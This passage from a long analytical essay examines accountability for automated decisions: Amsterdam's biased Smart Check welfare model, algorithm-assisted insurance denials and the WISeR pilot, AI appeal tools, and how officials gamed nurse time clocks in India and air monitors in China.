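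Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, staff had labelled more than half of those cases investigation-worthy, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only around 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Smart Check was therefore learning to predict staff judgments rather than fraud itself.

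### Bias, and four ways to measure it

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. Nationality was not one of the model's 15 inputs, so these differences presumably arose because some of the inputs were correlated with it.

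Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone in the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of everyone in the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

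Non-Dutch applicants do worse in every row except the last, where a flag against a Dutch person is more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice made the last row worse. The table implies that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch group and 47% of the Dutch group to be worth investigating. To reduce wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants, the model has to flag them only on stronger signs. Those it still flags are then more likely to have a real problem, so the gap between the groups in the share of flags that are wrong widens. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap did widen.

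To correct the model, the city used a standard technique called reweighting. In the training data, it gave more weight to Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less weight to everyone else. Characteristics common among non-Western applicants then raised the score less. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

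The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

### The pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 live applications between the spring and August of 2023. This time, people it flagged could face a real investigation.

Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding files that warranted one. Its bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

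The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to a summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, which presents the city's research, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It is hard to tell which verdict on performance is right, because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports says that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, nobody could compare the two on the same files. But according to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. If there was no such parallel review, both verdicts depend on comparisons with earlier applications, which may have differed.

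The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the files used to train the model deserved investigation, so it would overestimate how often ordinary applicants' files had problems. The city could have raised the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot wrongly flagged 80 people, out of equal numbers of male and female applicants. A 22% gap would mean 44 women and 36 men, and an unbiased system would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. With 240 wrongly flagged people, a 22% gap or larger would still occur about one time in seven. These totals are invented, but they suggest that 1,600 applications were too few to settle whether the model discriminated by sex.

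### Who stopped it

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. It was to continue only if the city could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and the city could not. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about twelve more months of testing. The city council agreed with Groot Wassink in April 2024.

In Amsterdam, the department had to prove that its software was fair, whereas under Robodebt, people who received a demand had to prove that they owed nothing. An inconclusive result was enough to end the Amsterdam project. Groot Wassink told the council that defending a heavily biased algorithm would have been very difficult: "There would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me about that." He was accountable in Bovens's sense because he had to explain himself to people who could damage his career.

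The welfare recipients had much less power. The Participation Council, which existed until 2024, was an advisory body of up to 15 recipients, advocates and other representatives. It heard about the plan in late 2021 and told the city to stop in March 2022. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. In response, the city removed age and some other variables, then went ahead with the pilot a year later. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation "played a crucial role" in development. That is fair about the variables, but the council had asked the city to cancel the plan and had no way to force it to.

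Expert review did not stop the project either. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, opposed it, and in early November 2023 he formally recommended ending it. City councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month set for its launch. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the department was informing them, not asking for a vote.

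Amsterdam was unusually open to outside scrutiny. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code in January 2023, the city handed it over at once. Privacy law barred it from releasing applicants' records, so reporters later sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement its staff know of. The findings appeared in 2025, too late to affect the city's decision to cancel the model. But officials knew during the pilot that the journalists who had just exposed bias in Rotterdam's welfare algorithm were examining theirs, and this may have made them more careful.

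The public register was less informative. Its entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still repeats the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally and chooses files better than staff do. Other Dutch agencies may publish less. According to a letter in the 2025–2026 papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, agencies that can justify it may withhold details of risk-selection algorithms that fraudsters could exploit.

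The childcare scandal influenced these events. De Koning thought the Participation Council feared another one, and Bodaar said the city had learned from the past. In 2013, when the news carried stories of migrants cheating, Parliament had demanded stricter fraud checks. Ten years later, a politician in Amsterdam had more to fear from a biased algorithm than from some undetected fraud. Elected officials could intervene in both periods, but critics would now punish them for different failures.

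### Failed technology or a successful test

De Zwart thinks the case proves that careful engineering cannot make such a system fair. He says the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea". Correcting for nationality does not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district, and a city cannot test every combination. He also doubts that a government may use past data to judge what individual citizens will do. Amnesty International (2026) takes a similar position in a report that gives lawyers and judges arguments for contesting risk profiling under human rights law. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) includes Smart Check among six AI systems studied as possible enablers of authoritarian practices.

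Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Caseworkers also judge applicants by patterns they have seen before, and nobody has tested how they treat migrant women in particular districts. On this reading, Amsterdam's experiment worked, because the city tested the tool on a limited number of people and dropped it when the results were poor, after spending roughly €535,000. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only after journalists investigated it.

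The second reading better describes what happened in 2023, but De Zwart has a stronger case about what the city chose to build. He asks why it did not write an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes trace discriminatory Dutch systems to widely shared beliefs about deserving and undeserving citizens rather than to the prejudices of individual programmers. A department that believes many applicants are cheating will buy tools for catching cheats, as the fixed-incentives view predicts. Still, Smart Check's stated purpose included sparing honest applicants, and the city gave up a projected €2.4 million a year when it could not show that the model was fair.

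### Would a better model have survived?

Amsterdam would probably have continued with a more accurate model, at least for a while. Groot Wassink objected to possible discrimination, and he might have continued if a larger pilot had shown equal treatment and fewer needless investigations. Higher accuracy also eases the conflict between definitions of fairness. A model that never flagged anyone wrongly would have zeros in the last three rows of the table for both groups, and people could argue only about whether the groups should be flagged at equal rates.

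But accuracy here means agreement with the city's investigators. If they wrongly found fault with some groups more often than others, a more capable model would reproduce that pattern more faithfully, and testing it against their later judgments might not reveal the problem. To get better labels, the city would have to investigate a random sample of applications, including ones that raised no suspicion, and have several people judge each file independently. That would put more honest applicants through investigations for the sake of measurement. The Participation Council's objection would also remain, because even a perfect model would have to process everyone's data to find the 3%.

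Bodaar now says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. It has gone back to its caseworkers, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls "a bit like no decision". The city discovered the caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch applicants only because it needed something to compare the model with. Before any of these tests, the city council had asked how the department prevents bias in handling applications, according to a letter from the municipality (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed publication several times by mid-2025.

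## American health insurers: denials and appeals by algorithm

Amsterdam gave up a projected €2.4 million a year when it dropped Smart Check. An American health insurer that stopped refusing doubtful requests would give up far more, and its managers would have to explain the loss to shareholders. But its patients have a right to appeal, most who appeal win, and they can now use software to write the letter. If giving cheap AI to the people affected can make an institution more careful, the effect should be visible among health insurers.

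### Asking permission

Medicare is the American government's health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, a private insurer provides the same benefits under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member. Within limits, the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care, so it can gain $10,000 by refusing to pay for a $10,000 stay in a nursing facility.

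Insurers control this spending largely through prior authorization. Before treatment, a doctor's office sends the insurer a request with the patient's records, and the insurer checks it against the coverage rules and approves or denies it. The patient or doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider a denial. If the insurer upholds it on medical grounds, the case goes to an outside reviewer. Medicare Advantage insurers made almost 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied 7.7% of the requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research group.

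Insurers have a respectable reason for refusing some treatments. Doctors who charge for each procedure earn more by doing more, and Congress created Medicare Advantage partly in the hope that private plans would contain costs. But an insurer saves the same amount whether the treatment it refuses is useless or necessary.

### What nH Predict estimates

Elderly patients often go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where they get daily nursing or therapy before going home. Medicare covers the stay only while they need that level of care, so somebody has to decide when the need ends. UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer, leaves that work to naviHealth, which its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought in 2020.

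NaviHealth's staff use a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier patients (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). It estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much therapy and help at home they will need, how much function they will regain and how likely they are to return to hospital.

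Potter, a critic of the industry, also recounts the news site STAT's reporting on naviHealth's internal documents. For 2023, the company set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left staff no room for judgment. If it applied to an average over many patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening others'.

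UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, deal with patients and facilities and may approve care but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". The company adds that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023 but still use it for patients already in a facility.

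According to the same document, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. So even if a physician signs every denial, as UnitedHealth says, the forecast could influence which patients come up for review and when. A coordinator under pressure to match the forecast would have a reason to refer a patient to a physician once the predicted days ran out. Whether that happened depends more on coordinators' targets, pay and discipline than on the software.

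### The Senate's figures

In October 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report by its majority staff on care after a hospital stay. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 was about nine times the 2019 rate.

Those figures are often quoted as a comparison of denials before and after automation, but they only partly support that comparison. NaviHealth took over these reviews in July 2019, so the 2020 figures already come from after the change. It brought new staff and procedures along with the tool, and UnitedHealth says it has never used nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, both of which count towards the overall rate. Insurers also waived some approvals early in the pandemic,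 which would make the 2020 denial rate look unusually low. The rise was real and large, but the figures can't show how much of it came from the algorithm and how much from naviHealth's other changes.

A federal regulation now requires insurers to publish their prior authorization results. Hughes (2026) reports in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* that denial rates in the first batch, for 2025, ranged from 2% to 25% depending on the insurer. These rates combine all kinds of care, so they do not update the Senate's nursing-facility figures. Some of the variation may come from insurers requiring approval for different things.

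### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it had used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to deny care. They hope to represent everyone in the same position since November 2019.

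In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on whether a patient was entitled to care. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. Both rest on documents UnitedHealthcare gives its members, which say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The court will therefore rule on whether the company followed those documents, not on whether Lokken needed more than 19 days of care. An insurer might avoid a similar lawsuit just by changing how its documents describe who makes decisions.

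UnitedHealth then tried to confine the early evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The magistrate judge handling the evidence refused, and on March 9, 2026 ruled on what the company must hand over. U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers, among other things:

- policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, more than two years before the tool arrived;
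- records of why the company developed nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to supplant physicians' decisions;
- documents on any savings it expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth;
- evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care;
- the work and membership of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board.

The court refused to make the company release the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines, which it considered irrelevant to a contract claim. It also refused to order the release of the company's general profit figures. The patients' lawyers can still find out whether managers pushed staff to follow the tool's forecasts, but they will have a harder time showing whether the forecasts were accurate.

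The order does not resolve any of the allegations, and it explicitly leaves for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. When Potter reviewed the case at the end of September 2026, almost three years after it began, the plaintiffs had only survived the motion to dismiss and obtained internal records. No court has found that UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar class action. Patients have also sued Cigna over a system called PxDx, which they allege let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, Cigna still had a physician sign each denial, but the physician gave the claim almost no attention.

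### How often a denial is overturned

The Lokken complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that those who did won about 90% of the time. If both figures are right, fewer than one denial in 500 was reversed. The "90% error rate" in many headlines is the alleged success rate among patients who appealed.

Better figures exist for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage as a whole. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. Insurers therefore reversed 9.3% of all denials at least in part, and left about 3.7 million of the roughly 4.1 million unchanged.

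Appealed denials are not typical, so they don't show that four in five of all denials are wrong. Doctors and patients are more likely to appeal when the case is strong and the treatment matters, and many appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. An appeal would probably not have changed many of the unappealed denials.

This affects q, the chance in the worked model that a *wrong* decision is contested and overturned. The 9.3% describes all denials, right and wrong. If every reversal corrected a wrong denial, q depends on how many wrong denials there were:

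| Share of denials that were wrong | Estimate of q |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 14% | 66% |

Nobody knows which row is right, but in the model, deterring an agency with cheap software required a q of about 65%, or 98% if the agency paid no penalty when it lost. An insurer that loses an ordinary appeal usually just has to pay for the care it should have covered. Unless wrong denials are a small minority of all denials, patients challenge too few of them to make denying unprofitable.

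Denials may be overturned less often outside Medicare Advantage. The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* cites an analysis by Archelle Georgiou, a former health-care executive, who found the available data limited. In the data she could obtain, people appealed 7% of denied claims and won two-thirds of those appeals, so under 5% of denials were overturned.

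### WISeR: paying companies for denials

Traditional Medicare used to require advance permission for only a short list of services. On January 1, 2026, it extended the requirement to 41 more types of services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The additions include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, all of which CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, runs to the end of 2031.

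Six technology companies use AI to help review the requests. A doctor can treat a patient without submitting a request, but one of the companies then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending they prevent, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

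Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company's payment for a denied request starts from the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the average were $1,000 and the company's share came to 10%, it would earn $100 for a denial that stood and nothing for an approval.

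CMS built in several protections. A licensed clinician must confirm every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review but gets paid at most once per patient and service. If an appeal succeeds, the company loses its payment. CMS also audits decisions and can cut the pay of companies that perform badly. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued to obtain the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%.

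In the model's terms, the clinician rule helps because it makes a denial more expensive to produce than an approval. Unlimited resubmission may help more, since it takes the doctor little effort and the company has to pay a reviewer again. The threat of appeal is weaker, because a company that loses an appeal gives back money it should never have earned, and in 2022 doctors and patients appealed only 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare.

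#### Delays and denials

The launch went badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had three days to decide each case, but 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health in Washington State and threatened to withhold money from Innovaccer in Ohio, whose online portal was not working a month after it was due to open. Genzeon and Zyter blamed the rushed start and said they had largely fixed the problems.

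The records EFF obtained mention one request that went unanswered for 83 days. But they also show that Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve everything until the software was ready. For a time, then, Ohio's patients may have had the least capable system and the fewest denials.

Delay can harm patients even when treatment is eventually approved. Senator Cantwell's office describes a retired mailman in Washington state named Edgerly, whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. A WISeR reviewer denied his steroid injection on March 4, and he got approval on March 30, more than seven weeks after he first applied. In a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks.

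Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. In Texas, the first round of review approved 62% of requests, and human review raised this to 84%, according to Washington Post figures relayed by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. Human reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the first round had not approved. In its lawsuit, EFF contrasts the 84% with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage.

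That contrast does not show that the new companies are denying care for profit. In 2024, before WISeR, traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests, a much higher share than private insurers did, although its contractors had no stake in the savings. It required prior authorization only for services where it suspected abuse, so a larger share of requests failed. The services behind the 16% denial rate in Texas were chosen for the same reason. Virtix's record is harder to explain by the choice of services.

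#### Treatments that nobody requested

The best measurement so far is of the treatments patients received, not of the decisions themselves. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared health records from the six pilot states with records from elsewhere, before and after the pilot began. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) notes that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused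 the drop.

Neprash said the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it was surely delayed or denied. But Barnett thinks that doctors "may be adapting rapidly", and one way to adapt is to stop proposing a treatment that now involves paperwork. The patient may then never hear of the treatment, and there is no denial to appeal. Appeal figures leave out these patients, whether the injection they missed because of the pilot was useless or useful.

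Congress has not stopped the pilot programme. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the ban never became law, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could try to put a ban in the next one.

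### AI on the patient's side

To appeal a denial, a patient has to work out the insurer's reason, find the rule it applied, gather records that satisfy the rule and write all this up before a deadline, often while ill. Language models do most of this well. Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health offer free tools that draft an appeal from the denial letter and the patient's details. Claimable sells a similar service, and an ordinary chatbot can also write a decent letter. Doctors' offices, which file many of the appeals, can use the same software.

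Claimable has advertised a success rate above 80%, but that figure alone is weak evidence that the tool helps, because about 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2024 anyway. Some of its customers have other kinds of insurance, where the usual rate may be lower. However, its customers are also people determined enough to seek help, and the company has an incentive to choose promising cases, both of which could raise its success rate. A convincing test would offer the software to a random half of the people who had just received a denial, then compare how many in each half got the treatment. No such trial seems to have been published.

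The tools could matter most by getting more people to appeal. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, and was 11.5% in 2024. Chatbots were widely available by 2024, but availability alone did not produce a surge in appeals. That year's models were much weaker than today's, and specialised appeal tools had barely started, so the national figures are too early to judge the tools by.

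The model gives an idea of what a surge would do. Suppose each denial saves the insurer 1,000 and costs 20 to produce, and that wrong denials are appealed and reversed at the rates in the table:

| Share appealed | Share of appeals won | q | Penalty per lost appeal needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | about 9,560 |
| 50% | 80.7% | 40% | about 1,430 |
| 100% | 80.7% | 81% | about 210 |

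If more patients appeal, a much smaller penalty is enough to deter insurers, but some penalty is still needed. Even if everyone appealed, an insurer that only had to pay the claims it lost would still save money on the fifth it won. Patients' win rate might also fall if people with weaker cases appealed too, and reviewers with more appeals to read might take longer to decide all of them.

#### Can automated replies cancel the gain?

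Answering an appeal also costs the insurer money, which acts as a small penalty for denying requests. In the last row of the table, where everyone appeals, a wrong denial loses the insurer 77 on average if each answer takes 250 worth of a clinician's time, so the insurer would do better to approve the request. If software cuts the cost of an answer to 20, the same denial earns the insurer 153. Automated replies could therefore undo the deterrent effect of automated appeals even if the insurer wins no more cases than before.

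Medicare Advantage rules prevent insurers from lawfully wearing patients down with endless generated refusals. A physician who took no part in the original denial must review any appeal on medical necessity, and if the insurer upholds the denial, the case goes to an outside reviewer without the patient having to ask. In most other private insurance, the patient has to request outside review, so a fluent, automatically generated refusal at the first stage could end many more disputes. The allegations against Cigna also suggest that a required physician's review can be cursory when nobody checks how long it takes.

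There is no good evidence yet on how far insurers have automated their answers to appeals, or on whether patients lose more often as a result. Patients had not begun to lose more often by 2024, as they won more than 80% of appeals in both 2023 and 2024. Those who appeal have kept most of their power to get an individual decision changed.

Losing appeals does not seem to have made insurers more reluctant to deny requests. By Potter's figures, Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 6.4% of prior authorization requests in 2023 and lost more than four-fifths of the appeals, but the following year they denied 7.7%. After years of complaints from doctors and patients, insurers have promised to ease prior authorization, and by the industry's own count they have cut it by a little over 10%.

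## Machines that check on officials: India, China, Brazil and Albania

A superior has more power over officials than a patient has over an insurer. A district health chief can cut a nurse's pay, and a national government can end a mayor's career, if they know how the nurse or mayor behaves. Machines can supply that knowledge cheaply, so superiors might use them to discipline officials whom patients and residents cannot.

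The best evidence comes from time clocks for Indian nurses and automatic air monitors in Chinese cities, because researchers could measure what officials did with and without the machines. Both are automatic monitoring rather than AI. The other two examples involve AI: economists have tested a machine-learning method for choosing which Brazilian municipalities to audit, and Albania has appointed a piece of software as a government minister.

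### What a monitor can change

A principal usually has to judge an agent's work by the agent's own reports. For example, a nurse fills in her own attendance register, and a city reports its own air quality. A machine that the agent cannot alter gives the principal a separate source of information.

Suppose an official gains B from some misconduct. A monitor detects it with probability d, whoever receives the evidence acts on it with probability a, and the punishment costs the official P. Misconduct pays whenever

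B > d × a × P.

The product d × a has the same role as q, the chance of successful challenge, in the earlier model, but here a superior makes the challenge instead of the person harmed. Suppose staying at home is worth 100 to an official and punishment costs 400. If the superior always acts, a machine that raises d from 10% to 90% raises the expected punishment from 40 to 360, so the official comes to work. If the superior acts only one time in ten, the same machine raises it from 4 to 36, and the official still stays at home.

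Governments have many layers, so their response to monitoring is hard to predict. Mid-level officials may be ordered from the top to monitor the staff they supervise, and then face complaints from those staff, who work alongside them.

### India: time clocks for nurses

Village health centres in Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, are supposed to open six days a week. A survey in 2002 and 2003 found them closed 56% of the time, and the nurse was on duty nearby in only 12% of those cases. Seva Mandir, a local charity, had halved teacher absence in its own schools by checking attendance strictly and tying rewards to it. The charity persuaded the government to try something similar with nurses.

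Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, evaluated the scheme in a randomised experiment. At 33 randomly chosen centres with a single nurse, Seva Mandir monitored her every Monday, when all nurses were required to be at their centres. Another 39 single-nurse centres served as a comparison group. At 16 centres with two nurses, Seva Mandir checked three days a week on the second nurse, who worked on a yearly contract. Second nurses at 12 other centres served as the comparison group.

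A monitored nurse had to stamp a register on the wall three times a day, using a locked, password-protected machine that printed the date and time. From February 2006, a nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. If she did so again in a second month, the government would suspend her. To measure the result, the researchers sent field officers on unannounced visits to see who was there and take a dated photograph, instead of relying on the stamps.

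At first the scheme worked very well. Between May and October 2006, the visitors found 59% of the monitored single nurses at work on Mondays, against 30% in the comparison group. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, it was about 25% for the monitored nurses and about 35% for the others. Attendance among the monitored contract nurses fell from over 60% to about 30% in fourteen months.

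#### How the scheme came undone

As nurses stopped coming, the official registers showed few extra absences but many more "machine problems" and "exempt days". A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she had a working one, and she could delay that by being away from the centre when Seva Mandir's staff came to replace it. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall, as the nurses had told Seva Mandir they would.

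Nurses could break machines by themselves, but they needed officials at the larger health centre above them to confirm exempt days. A day was exempt, and counted as attendance, if the nurse had other government work, such as a meeting or a vaccination round. Missing exactly half the days carried no penalty, so in a month with four Mondays, a nurse who never came in needed only two exempt days to keep her full pay. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of official meetings had not risen. The increase in exempt days came from fieldwork that nobody could check, and the officials would not share their own lists of exemptions.

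The district's chief medical officer knew or could have known about this, because Seva Mandir sent figures and graphs showing the rise in exempt days. The penalties officially remained in place, but hardly anyone received one in the later months.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the health officials' position. The officials could hardly refuse an idea that came from the head of the district, but they also had to face the nurses' anger. Openly asking to cancel a rule that required nurses to come to work half the time would have been embarrassing. Granting exemptions let the officials obey on paper, which left the head of the district no grounds to discipline anyone.

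Villagers did not object either. The number of patients did not rise even while the nurses were coming to work, and visitors found, on average, fewer than one patient at an open centre. People may have given up on the public system or not had time to notice the change. Many also distrusted the nurses, suspecting that they cared only about sterilising people. Villagers could reach the health administration only through a state legislator, who represented many villages with many other demands.

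*Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from J-PAL, the research centre where the three economists worked, concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over the penalties. The charity's schools suggest that discretion is a problem when the people who have it gain little from enforcing the rules. Seva Mandir presumably had discretion too, but it ran the schools and wanted the teachers in class. The people with discretion over the nurses' penalties had little to gain from an open health centre.

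A better device would have closed some of the gaps and so raised d. A phone that recognised the nurse's face and recorded her location could have shown that she spent her "survey day" at home, and she could not easily have claimed every month that a wall had broken it. But the chief medical officer already had evidence that the exemptions were suspicious and did nothing, so the only result might have been a more detailed record of the nurses' absences.

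### China: automatic air monitors

In 2013 China's central government began what it called a war on pollution. It set each province a target for reducing particles in the air, and it had already made meeting environmental targets a condition for promoting mayors. But city officials controlled the pollution readings, so the government risked promoting those who falsified them most. It therefore had a strong reason to want accurate information, at least about its own subordinates.

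It responded by automating the monitoring stations, which began sending their readings directly to the centre. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to measure how much pollution officials had been hiding. They compared readings from just before and just after automation at 654 stations in 123 cities, a method known as a regression discontinuity design. Pollution should not rise just because a station is automated, so a sudden jump in the readings indicates earlier under-reporting.

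After the switch to automatic stations, reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. Officials had therefore been reporting roughly three-quarters of what the automatic stations measured. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, puts the average increase at 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. The estimates showed an increase in more than 70% of cities, and it was statistically significant in 33 of them. If the new instruments simply read higher, reported levels should have jumped nearly everywhere, so the uneven pattern fits manipulation better.

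Residents also benefited. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests people had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the official figures.

#### Did officials clean the air?

Accurate pollution readings don't make the air cleaner unless someone acts on them. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2020) studied 177 smaller cities that got their first monitors in 2015. Local governments became 60% more likely to punish a polluting firm within ten kilometres of a monitor than one further away in the same city. They also punished firms more in dry spells, when pollution builds up, whereas enforcement without monitors had not varied with the weather.

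Officials might have cleaned up only the air around the monitors, so Axbard and Deng used satellite data to measure pollution across whole cities. The typical city had three monitors, and each additional monitor raised enforcement by about 20% and cut pollution by about 3%.

The effect seems to have depended on the mayor's age. Chinese city leaders past their late fifties have little chance of promotion, and Axbard and Deng found signs that the monitors worked only where the mayor could still be promoted and so had a reason to worry about bad readings. They also found little evidence that the monitors led residents to search more for information about pollution, so public pressure probably did not drive the change.

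#### Gaming the monitors

City officials soon found ways to lower the new stations' readings. Some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became implausibly low. In 2016 the central government took control of the stations from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself and gave each one cities scattered across several provinces, so that the firms would not grow close to local officials.

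Axbard and Deng found that readings matched the satellite data better after this change, and that monitors had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution. But Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, show that some cities found a way to influence the firms that ran their official stations. A city could not pay a firm for that work, but it could hire the firm for other work, such as running extra stations in an industrial zone.

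After the reform, cities became much more likely to sign contracts with the firms that ran their official monitoring stations. Among pairs of cities and firms that did any business between 2015 and 2018, the chance of a contract in a given quarter had been 12.5%. It rose by 16.6 percentage points more for firms that ran the city's stations than for other firms. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5%, but satellite readings did not change. Factories near the stations tended to be large and dirty, and penalties for air pollution shifted away from them towards smaller factories further away.

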